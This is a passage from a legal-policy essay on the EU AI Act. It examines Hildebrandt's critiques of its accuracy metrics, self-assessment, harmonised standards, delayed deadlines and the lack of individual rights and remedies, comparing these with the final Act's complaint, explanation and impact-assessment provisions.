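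The provider can also usually improve one measure by letting another get worse, so someone has to choose which errors to reduce. If the provider sets the system to require a closer match before raising an alarm, fewer innocent people are stopped but more wanted people are missed.

The European Commission's *Article 15* requires providers to declare the "relevant accuracy metrics" in the instructions for use, but it does not name precision or recall, the two metrics Hildebrandt wanted. It also requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. The phrase about relevant metrics was already in the proposal and is broad enough to include precision and recall, but a provider can still argue that another metric is the relevant one. The instructions also go to the deployer, so a passer-by whom the police stop by mistake may never see them.

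Even a good set of metrics depends on what the tester counts as a correct answer. In her 2023 slides for a conference at the EU's Court of Justice, Hildebrandt warned that performance metrics rest on an "assumed ground truth", which is itself a proxy. A tester can look up whether a passer-by is on a watch list, but it is harder to say which applications a welfare agency should have refused, so a developer may use the officials' past decisions as the right answers. High precision then means that the software agrees with the officials, including when they were wrong.

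The same slides distinguish verification from validation. Verification is an internal check of whether the system is mathematically correct, given how its makers formalised the task. Validation is a check of whether that formalisation serves the real goal. In her example, the goal "do justice" becomes the requirement to treat like cases alike, which becomes a technical instruction to select relevant features. A program can carry out the instruction perfectly and still treat people unjustly if someone chose the wrong features. The slides concern legal technologies and do not discuss the AI Act, but they help explain why she cared so much about who would assess a high-risk system.

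### Self-assessment or an independent check

Article 43 determines who carries out the conformity assessment. The proposal and the final Act have the same basic structure, which the European Commission's *Article 43* sets out.

| Type of high-risk system | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Biometric systems, if the provider has fully applied harmonised standards or the Commission's common specifications | The provider alone or with a notified body, as the provider prefers |
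| Biometric systems in other cases | A notified body |
| All other uses in Annex III, such as recruitment, education and social benefits | The provider alone |
| Products under existing safety law, such as medical devices | Whoever that law requires, with the AI requirements included |

A provider working alone follows a procedure called internal control. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*, the provider verifies its own quality management system, compares its technical documentation with the Act's requirements, and checks its design and development process. In the other procedure, described in the European Commission's *Annex VII*, a notified body examines the documentation and the quality management system, which it continues to monitor. The notified body may inspect the data sets where necessary, and run its own tests if the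 provider's evidence does not satisfy it.

Hildebrandt wanted notified bodies "with clear expertise in the domain of fundamental rights impact" to take part in assessing every system in Annex III. Otherwise, she argued, providers and deployers would ignore the risks to fundamental rights, since "they may simply have no clue and certainly no incentive". A company that finds that its recruitment software discriminates has to delay the launch and pay to fix it. If the company never checks, rejected applicants are unlikely to find out, because each sees only their own rejection.

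The Commission's case for self-assessment was partly practical. It described AI, in the memorandum accompanying its proposal, as a very innovative sector where auditing expertise was only beginning to accumulate. According to Recital 125 of the final Act, professional certifiers have experience with product safety, but the risks here are of a different kind, so their role should be limited "at least in an initial phase". A shortage of qualified assessors would delay good products, and fees would burden small companies most. Some critics find the Act too burdensome even without a wider role for notified bodies. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that it overregulates and demands too much of high-risk systems.

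Hildebrandt partly accepted the practical argument. She wrote that she understood the hesitation "at this point", and proposed giving notified bodies three years from the law's entry into force to develop the necessary auditing skills. After that, providers would have to involve these bodies.

A harder objection is that an outside assessor may not be very independent, since the provider generally chooses and pays the notified body. For example, the German certifier TÜV Rheinland had approved the quality system of PIP, a French company that was filling breast implants with industrial silicone. An assessor of recruitment software would face the same commercial pressure, and discrimination can be harder to detect than the wrong silicone. This is a reason to supervise notified bodies closely, but it does not make self-assessment more reliable, since a provider has an even stronger interest in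 its own success.

The final Act relies on self-assessment for everything in Annex III except biometrics. Under Article 43(6), the Commission may extend the role of notified bodies to the other uses, after considering how well internal control works and whether enough assessors are available. The proposal already contained this power, which Hildebrandt's version would have turned into an obligation with a deadline.

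Assessors are in short supply. In its November 2025 proposal to amend the Act, the Commission reported delays in designating the bodies that carry out conformity assessments. The law may help to prolong the shortage. In 2026, the European Parliament and Council introduced a list of codes that describe what each notified body is competent to assess. The codes cover products, biometric systems and types of AI technology, and none is specific to recruitment or social benefits. Certifiers have little reason to train staff for assessments that no provider has to buy, so waiting for capacity before requiring independent checks could mean waiting indefinitely. Hildebrandt's fixed date would have given certifiers a reason to invest.

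### Who writes the standards

A provider's self-assessment would be easier to trust if it had to use a precise measure written by someone else, which harmonised standards are supposed to supply. Under Article 40, these standards create a presumption of compliance that is separate from the one about training data in Article 42.

The "Harmonisation" part of Hildebrandt's feedback deals with the limits on national law, and she does not discuss who writes the standards. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius did so in the same month, and wrote that standardisation is arguably where the "real rule-making" would take place. The work is done mainly by CEN and CENELEC, two private European organisations whose members are national standards bodies and committees. Companies may interpret the law themselves, but following a standard is usually cheaper and safer. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius pointed out that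 these organisations had little experience with fundamental rights, and that the European Parliament could not veto their standards.

The seemingly technical choice of how to define a phrase like "sufficiently representative" decides how much unequal treatment the law tolerates. One standard for recruitment software might require a minimum number of test cases for each ethnic group and limit how much the error rates may differ. Another might only require the provider to record which groups it had considered. A company could gain the presumption of conformity under either standard, but only the first would stop it from selling software that it knew worked badly for a minority.

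In *The European Union's AI Act*, Smuha and Yeung share the concern about leaving such choices to technical bodies, and see the reliance on providers' own assessments as another weakness. Marion Ho-Dac reaches a more constructive conclusion in *Considering Fundamental Rights in the European Standardisation of Artificial Intelligence*. She accepts many of the criticisms of the standardisation process but argues that AI standards should take fundamental rights into account because high-risk systems threaten those rights. Leaving rights out would not keep the standards neutral, because the recruitment company would still follow them and they would not address the applicants' rights.

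Ho-Dac's answer seems more useful while the Act depends on standards, but it works better for some rights than for others. A committee can specify how to measure differences in error rates, but it is much less clear how one could specify in advance whether an interference with someone's privacy is proportionate, because judges decide that from the facts of a case. Hildebrandt's point about proxies applies to standards too, since whoever writes the specification has interpreted the law, and the people affected need some way to dispute that interpretation.

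Without standards, each provider would decide privately what "sufficiently representative" means, and a small company might not know where to begin. The Commission can refuse to publish a standard in the EU's Official Journal, or publish it with a restriction, and the presumption of conformity then does not apply to the part it has rejected. It can also write its own common specifications.

### Missing standards and later deadlines

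Most of the standards do not exist yet, so there is little to dispute for now. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026, the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC in May 2023 to produce the standards by April 2025. They missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025. In October 2026 they published the first harmonised standard, which covers quality management systems for AI providers, while the others were still in development.

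A quality management standard describes how a company should organise its work, including who approves a design and how the company handles complaints. It does not specify how precise a face-matching system must be. National authorities have tried to provide guidance until the standards arrive. The Spanish AI supervisor, AESIA (2025), issued practical interim guidance on human oversight and referred readers to a draft European standard on logging, transparency and oversight.

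The European Parliament and Council's stated reasons for postponing the rules included the missing standards and member states' delays in setting up supervisory authorities. The duties for systems in Annex III were due to apply from 2 August 2026 and will now apply from 2 December 2027. For AI in products covered by existing safety law, the date moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Raposo calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and says the EU has only bought itself more time.

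The new timetable weakens one argument against Hildebrandt's transition. If the final Act had given notified bodies three years from its entry into force, that period would have ended on 1 August 2027, four months before providers of Annex III systems now have to comply. No provider would have needed an independent assessment earlier than it now has to carry out its own. There might still have been too few competent assessors by then.

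A further delay to the standards would lead to more independent assessment of biometric systems. If the relevant standards are still missing in December 2027 and the Commission has adopted no common specifications, providers of these systems will have to use a notified body. Once the standards are available, a provider that follows them in full can assess its own systems.

The rules are more lenient for systems already on the market. If a company lawfully sells the first copy of a recruitment tool in November 2027, recital 39 of the amending regulation lets it keep selling the same model to other employers without a conformity assessment, as long as the design stays the same. A significant design change ends the exemption, so the company has a reason not to redesign an ageing tool. Hildebrandt's objection to Article 42 applies here too, because the tool's training data will resemble current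 applicants less each year.

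## Rights, remedies and protection built into systems

The testing and certification rules set out providers' duties to the authorities. They are only part of legal protection by design, which also requires that people can dispute what a system does to them. Hildebrandt thought the proposal did much to control how companies build AI, but she objected that it gave affected people no rights of their own.

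### The Act as a choice architecture

In her 2022 article, Hildebrandt treats the AI Act as a choice architecture for companies. The provider of a high-risk system still decides what to build, but must check the training data and include logging. Many of these duties concern the research design, the default settings and the "backend", the part of a system that end-users cannot see or control. Developers decide what the system optimises before anyone reads its recommendations.

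Companies can read a law, argue in court about its meaning, or break it and face the consequences, whereas a nudge steers people without their noticing. Hildebrandt writes that the GDPR's choice architecture has "force of law not force of technology", so it does not rule out disobedience. She does not repeat the phrase for the AI Act, but she describes the norms in both laws as explicit, open to interpretation and therefore contestable.

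The disadvantage is that companies may well disobey. Hildebrandt suggested that cookie banners could do some good by slowing down tracking and reminding people that sharing data has consequences. Moraes (2026), in *From Ethics to effective Legal Protection*, also treats the banners as legal protection by design, but he cites research showing that deceptive designs lead people to accept more cookies than they need or realise. Hildebrandt accepted that much depends on enforcement and on whether companies come to see the rules as the right way to act. She said the AI Act also depends on enough money for national supervisors and on liability rules that might catch providers whose conformity assessment "turns out to be fake news".

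### Recommender systems

Hildebrandt made this argument about recommender systems. She considers them indispensable, because nobody could cope with so much information without a filter, but she objects to how they are funded. A video platform earns more when people keep watching, so its developers may use viewing time as a proxy for what viewers want. The system then promotes whatever holds viewers' attention, and their habits shift towards what is profitable. The developers can report that the system predicts preferences well, although it helped to create those preferences.

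Most recommender systems fell within the proposal's definition of AI, which named recommendations as one kind of output. Whether one was high-risk depended on its use. Software that recommends which applicants an employer should interview would be high-risk, but software that suggests films would not. Hildebrandt expected the AI Act to improve high-risk recommender systems, and relied on the GDPR and the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, to limit how companies target people. Most of the commercial feeds she criticises therefore fall outside the AI Act's detailed requirements. The final Act does cover some political recommender systems. The European Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes*, guidance on point 8 of Annex III, classifies specialised recommender systems for targeting political advertising as high-risk.

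Her example of learning analytics, software that tracks how students are doing, shows why the use matters so much. Suppose a university's system flags students who rarely log in. If a tutor uses the flag to offer help, a mistake leads to one unnecessary conversation. But the university might use the same flag to decide whom to exclude. A mistake could then deprive a student of a degree, and discrimination becomes a serious risk, because the students who rarely log in may be those who work in the evenings or share a computer.

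The proposal's Annex III already covered systems for assessing students, so the tutor's version could be high-risk too. The example mainly illustrates the provider's duty to manage risks from foreseeable uses as well as the intended one. The final Act can also place duties on the university, because under Article 25 an organisation that repurposes an ordinary system for a high-risk use takes on the provider's obligations.

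### Software that researches, applies or decides the law

Point 8 of the proposal's Annex III covered only systems that help judges research and apply the law. Hildebrandt wanted to add every AI system intended to "research, apply or decide positive law", meaning the law in force. This would include search tools for lawyers, software for legal advice and systems that public authorities use to automate decisions. In her lecture slides of November 2021, she wanted the high-risk label to cover both systems that execute coded rules and systems that learn from past cases. Providers would then have to validate and test their products before lawyers depend on them.

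In *Introductory Address*, Hildebrandt (2023) argues that regulating a search tool can be justified even when a human still makes the decision, because software can have an "effect on legal effect". A judge may trust its output too readily. A court that uses predictions to bring some cases forward also delays others, though nobody decided that those should wait. Officials who draft a statute in code alongside the ordinary text may start to avoid wording that the code cannot handle. Courts also have reasons to try such tools. In an article from Radboud University, Hildebrandt recalls that the European Court of Human Rights once had a backlog of 16,000 cases, and that people hoped systems that predict outcomes would help.

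The final Annex III extends point 8 to alternative dispute resolution, such as arbitration, but not to law firms. The annex covers software for public authorities only under other entries, such as those on social benefits, policing and asylum. Even for courts, the European Commission reads point 8 narrowly.

| Tool for a court | Status according to the Commission |
|---|---|
| Drafts a judgment from the facts and submissions | High-risk |
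| Selects precedents by analysing the facts and suggests how they apply | High-risk |
| Recommends whether a claim is admissible | High-risk |
| Searches published case law and summarises the results | Listed, but exempt as a narrow procedural task |
| Builds a timeline of events from the evidence | Not listed |
| Assigns cases to judges by specialisation and workload | Not listed |

Hildebrandt's rule seems too broad for a plain keyword search. A legal aid office that built one would face the same requirements as a company selling software that drafts judgments. The exemption for summaries is harder to defend, because a busy judge may read the summary instead of the decision and never learn of an exception it leaves out. In *AI for Cyberjustice*, Hildebrandt (2023) points out that even legal search depends on someone labelling documents and defining relevance, and that these choices imply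 a legal interpretation.

The larger gap is outside the courts. If a lawyer used software that analyses precedents to advise a tenant that she has no case, point 8 would not apply. If the tenant believes the advice, no judge will look at her case. In the same 2023 slides, Hildebrandt hoped that draft Article 28b, on the models behind chatbots, would help prevent false references in legal work. The final Act replaced that article with a chapter on general-purpose models, which contains no specific rule about invented citations.

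### Four missing rights

Hildebrandt's main objection was that the proposal was mainly administrative law, so the woman with a student lodger could not rely on any right in it if an agency's software wrongly refused her a benefit. Hildebrandt asked for four:

- a right not to be subject to prohibited AI practices;
- a right to object to decisions made by high-risk systems;
- a right to seek an injunction, a court order to stop or prevent something, against such a practice or decision, either personally or by mandating an NGO;
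- a right for specialised NGOs to seek an injunction in their own name to protect the first two rights.

Article 5 already bans these practices, but the first right would let people start cases themselves. A ban that only a regulator enforces depends on the regulator's budget and priorities, and as of early 2026 no authority had announced any action under Article 5.

Hildebrandt did not explain what should happen after someone objects to a decision. Under the GDPR's right to object, an organisation must stop processing the person's data unless it can show compelling grounds to continue. Stopping would not be enough for a refused applicant, who needs a new decision.

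The last two rights resemble Article 80 of the GDPR, which lets people mandate a non-profit body to act for them and lets member states allow such bodies to act without a mandate. The NGO's own right matters most when many people each suffer a little damage. In the earlier example of a campaign that persuades people not to vote, no single voter has much reason to pay for a lawsuit.

A regulator has some advantages over a court in these cases. It can employ technical staff and demand a provider's documents, and leaving enforcement to regulators reduces the risk that judges in different countries reach conflicting decisions about the same product. But the EU could have provided for both, as it did in the GDPR, which lets people complain to an authority and also go to court.

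### Complaints and explanations

The final Act adds two individual rights. None of Hildebrandt's known comments discuss them, so it is unclear whether she would consider them sufficient.

Under Article 85, anyone with grounds to believe that someone has broken the Act can complain to a market surveillance authority, the regulator that checks products on the market. According to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded*, this includes companies and other legal persons as well as individuals. An NGO can therefore complain in its own name, which is a small part of what Hildebrandt wanted. The authority must take the complaint into account in its work, but Article 85 does not entitle complainants to a ruling on their case. Steptoe describes the Act's rights as limited compared with those in other EU laws such as the GDPR.

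Article 86 is more useful to the refused applicant. It gives people a right to an explanation when a deployer bases a decision on a high-risk system's output. The decision must have legal effects or a similarly significant effect on them, in a way that they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Sacchetto and Carrer (2026), in *Ensuring rights in the age of AI*, say the aim is to enable people to understand and challenge the decision.

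The agency would have to tell the woman what part the software played in the decision and what the decision's main elements were. If she learns that the software treated a shared address as a shared household, she can argue on appeal that her lodger is a tenant. This right to an explanation also applies when an official makes the final decision, whereas the GDPR's rule on automated decisions covers only those based "solely" on automated processing.

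But Article 86 is weaker than a right to object, because it does not require the agency to reconsider its decision. It also covers only the systems listed in Annex III, except those for critical infrastructure. People also lose the right to an explanation if a provider successfully claims that a listed system is exempt because it does not materially influence decisions. According to the European Parliament, the rules for Annex III systems begin to apply on 2 December 2027, so people are unlikely to test Article 86 much before then.

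### Impact assessments

Article 27 requires some deployers to assess how a high-risk system may affect fundamental rights before they first use it. They must describe how they will use it, who is likely to be affected and what harm those people may suffer. They must also set out how humans will oversee it and what will happen if something goes wrong, including how people can complain. Then they must notify the market surveillance authority of the results.

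The proposed AI Act had no article on fundamental rights impact assessments (FRIAs), but Hildebrandt found much of the idea in the duties it placed on providers. Under the heading "FRIA in the proposed AI Act", *Privacy as the Right to an Incomputable Self* (Hildebrandt, 2021) argued that providers had a legal obligation to anticipate violations of fundamental rights and to avoid or mitigate them. For her, this raised Question Zero in a blunt form: "should we do ML [machine learning] here at all?" Article 27 of the final Act does not require deployers to justify using AI in the first place.

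The provider and the deployer of an AI system can anticipate different things. A company that sells benefits software can test how often it makes errors, but the agency that uses it knows how many of its applicants share a home and whether its officials ever overrule a computer. It therefore makes sense to require an assessment from both.

The duty in Article 27 covers public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and deployers that use AI for credit scoring or to assess risk and set prices in life and health insurance. It does not cover an ordinary company that uses AI to choose its staff. In September 2023, more than 150 professors had called for a mandatory assessment by both public and private institutions because they feared that negotiators would weaken the Parliament's version (ANSA, 2023), as later happened for private employers.

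Affected people may also never see the full assessment. In her lecture, Hildebrandt noted the same problem with the GDPR's impact assessments. She recommended one that set out concrete risks, but pointed out that it was available only because a Dutch broadcaster had published it. Under the final Act, public authorities must enter a summary of their findings in an EU database, with less openness for policing and migration. Other deployers do not have to publish a summary.

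### When an NGO can go to court

The final Act comes closest to Hildebrandt's fourth right by adding itself to the laws covered by Directive (EU) 2020/1828 on representative actions. The directive lets approved organisations sue businesses that harm consumers' collective interests. They can seek an injunction without a mandate from individual consumers and without proving that anyone suffered a loss. A consumer organisation might use the directive against a bank whose credit scoring system breaks the Act.

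An approved organisation cannot use the directive on behalf of everyone Hildebrandt had in mind. A job applicant is not acting as a consumer, and a welfare agency assessing a claim is not acting as a business. An NGO that specialises in discrimination may also not qualify, because each member state decides which organisations to approve and the directive is about consumers. National law may offer other ways into court, but then people's protection depends on where they live.

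### Liability for damage

An injunction stops a practice but does not compensate anyone. In 2021 Hildebrandt expected the Commission to propose liability rules in the first quarter of 2022, but it published its two proposals in September 2022.

The proposed AI Liability Directive would have helped people who sued on the ground that someone was at fault. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presumed that the fault had caused the system's harmful output. In slides from March 2023, Hildebrandt listed the directive under legal protection by design, for its "reasonable distribution of the burden of proof". The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement.

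The revised Product Liability Directive did become law and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product, so a person injured by a defective AI system need not prove that the manufacturer was careless. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence. The court must presume a defect if the manufacturer does not comply, or if the product did not meet mandatory safety rules meant to prevent the damage that occurred.

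In 2022 Hildebrandt hoped that the revision of the Product Liability Directive might make providers of high-risk recommender systems strictly liable. It does so only for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and loss of private data. A recital states that discrimination, privacy violations and purely financial loss do not trigger liability on their own. A patient may therefore have a claim if a hospital's AI system recommends the wrong dose, but a job applicant has no claim under this directive if a recruitment system rejects her because of her ethnicity.

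She would have to rely on discrimination law, the GDPR or national tort law. According to *Risk regulation and tort damage in the era of AI*, countries differ considerably in how their tort law compensates non-material harm, and many do not allow tort claims for purely financial loss. The withdrawn directive would not have changed which losses count, but it would have made it easier to link fault to the damage. Its withdrawal therefore does the most harm in cases that product liability does not cover.

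### Does the final Act provide legal protection by design?

Moraes, a researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, compares legal protection by design with ethics by design and argues that only law supplies three things: enforcement by authorities, courts that can end a dispute, and established methods for weighing competing interests. He finds all three in the final Act, for instance in its fines, conformity assessments and rules on managing risk.

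Moraes's main example is a public authority that uses AI to classify applicants for social benefits as eligible or ineligible. He bases it on the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority used software that treated nationality as a sign of possible fraud. Tens of thousands of families suffered financially, and the government resigned in January 2021. Moraes argues that with ethics by design, the authority might test for bias and set up a review board, but nobody outside could force it to act on what it found. Under the Act, the system would need a conformity assessment, logs and human oversight before the authority could use it. Applicants could later use Articles 85 and 86, and regulators and courts could intervene.

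Moraes writes that Article 27 requires providers to assess the impact of their systems, but the article binds deployers. The Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Simplifying European AI Regulation* lists it among the rules for deployers. In his example, the mistake matters if the authority buys its software, because the authority, not the seller, must carry out the assessment. He also cites Article 61 for monitoring after sale, but that was its number in the proposal, and it is Article 72 in the final Act.

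Moraes is less convincing when he uses conformity assessment as an example of how law settles disputes. The provider of benefits software carries out the assessment alone. The applicant has no part in it and, unlike a regulator, cannot reopen the question. His stronger claim is that institutions such as courts give the final answer, and that design features only provide the evidence those institutions need.

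This also suggests the best reply to Hildebrandt's demand for new rights. Applicants for benefits can usually appeal under national law already, but they lack information. The Act addresses this by requiring logs and giving them a right to an explanation. On this view, the Act can rely on national remedies and doesn't need its own injunction.

The Dutch case shows the weakness of that reply. The parents could appeal, but for years the highest administrative court upheld the tax authority's harsh reading of the law, under which a small mistake could mean repaying the whole benefit. An explanation of the software would have helped parents who did not know why the authority had singled them out, but it would not have changed that reading. They also might not have received an explanation under Article 86, because the Dutch software selected claims for closer inspection, and an authority could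 argue that selecting a claim is not yet a decision about the person. The system in Moraes's example, by contrast, assesses eligibility directly.

Hildebrandt's four rights would not have guaranteed a better result either, since the same judges might have heard the case. But they would have let an NGO challenge the selection of families by nationality without waiting for a family to discover it. In *The European Union's AI Act*, Smuha and Yeung question whether the law will provide "meaningful and effective protection" for affected people. Their doubt seems justified on this point. The Act requires the records that would expose such a practice and lets regulators demand them, but it gives applicants who suspect discrimination no right to see them.
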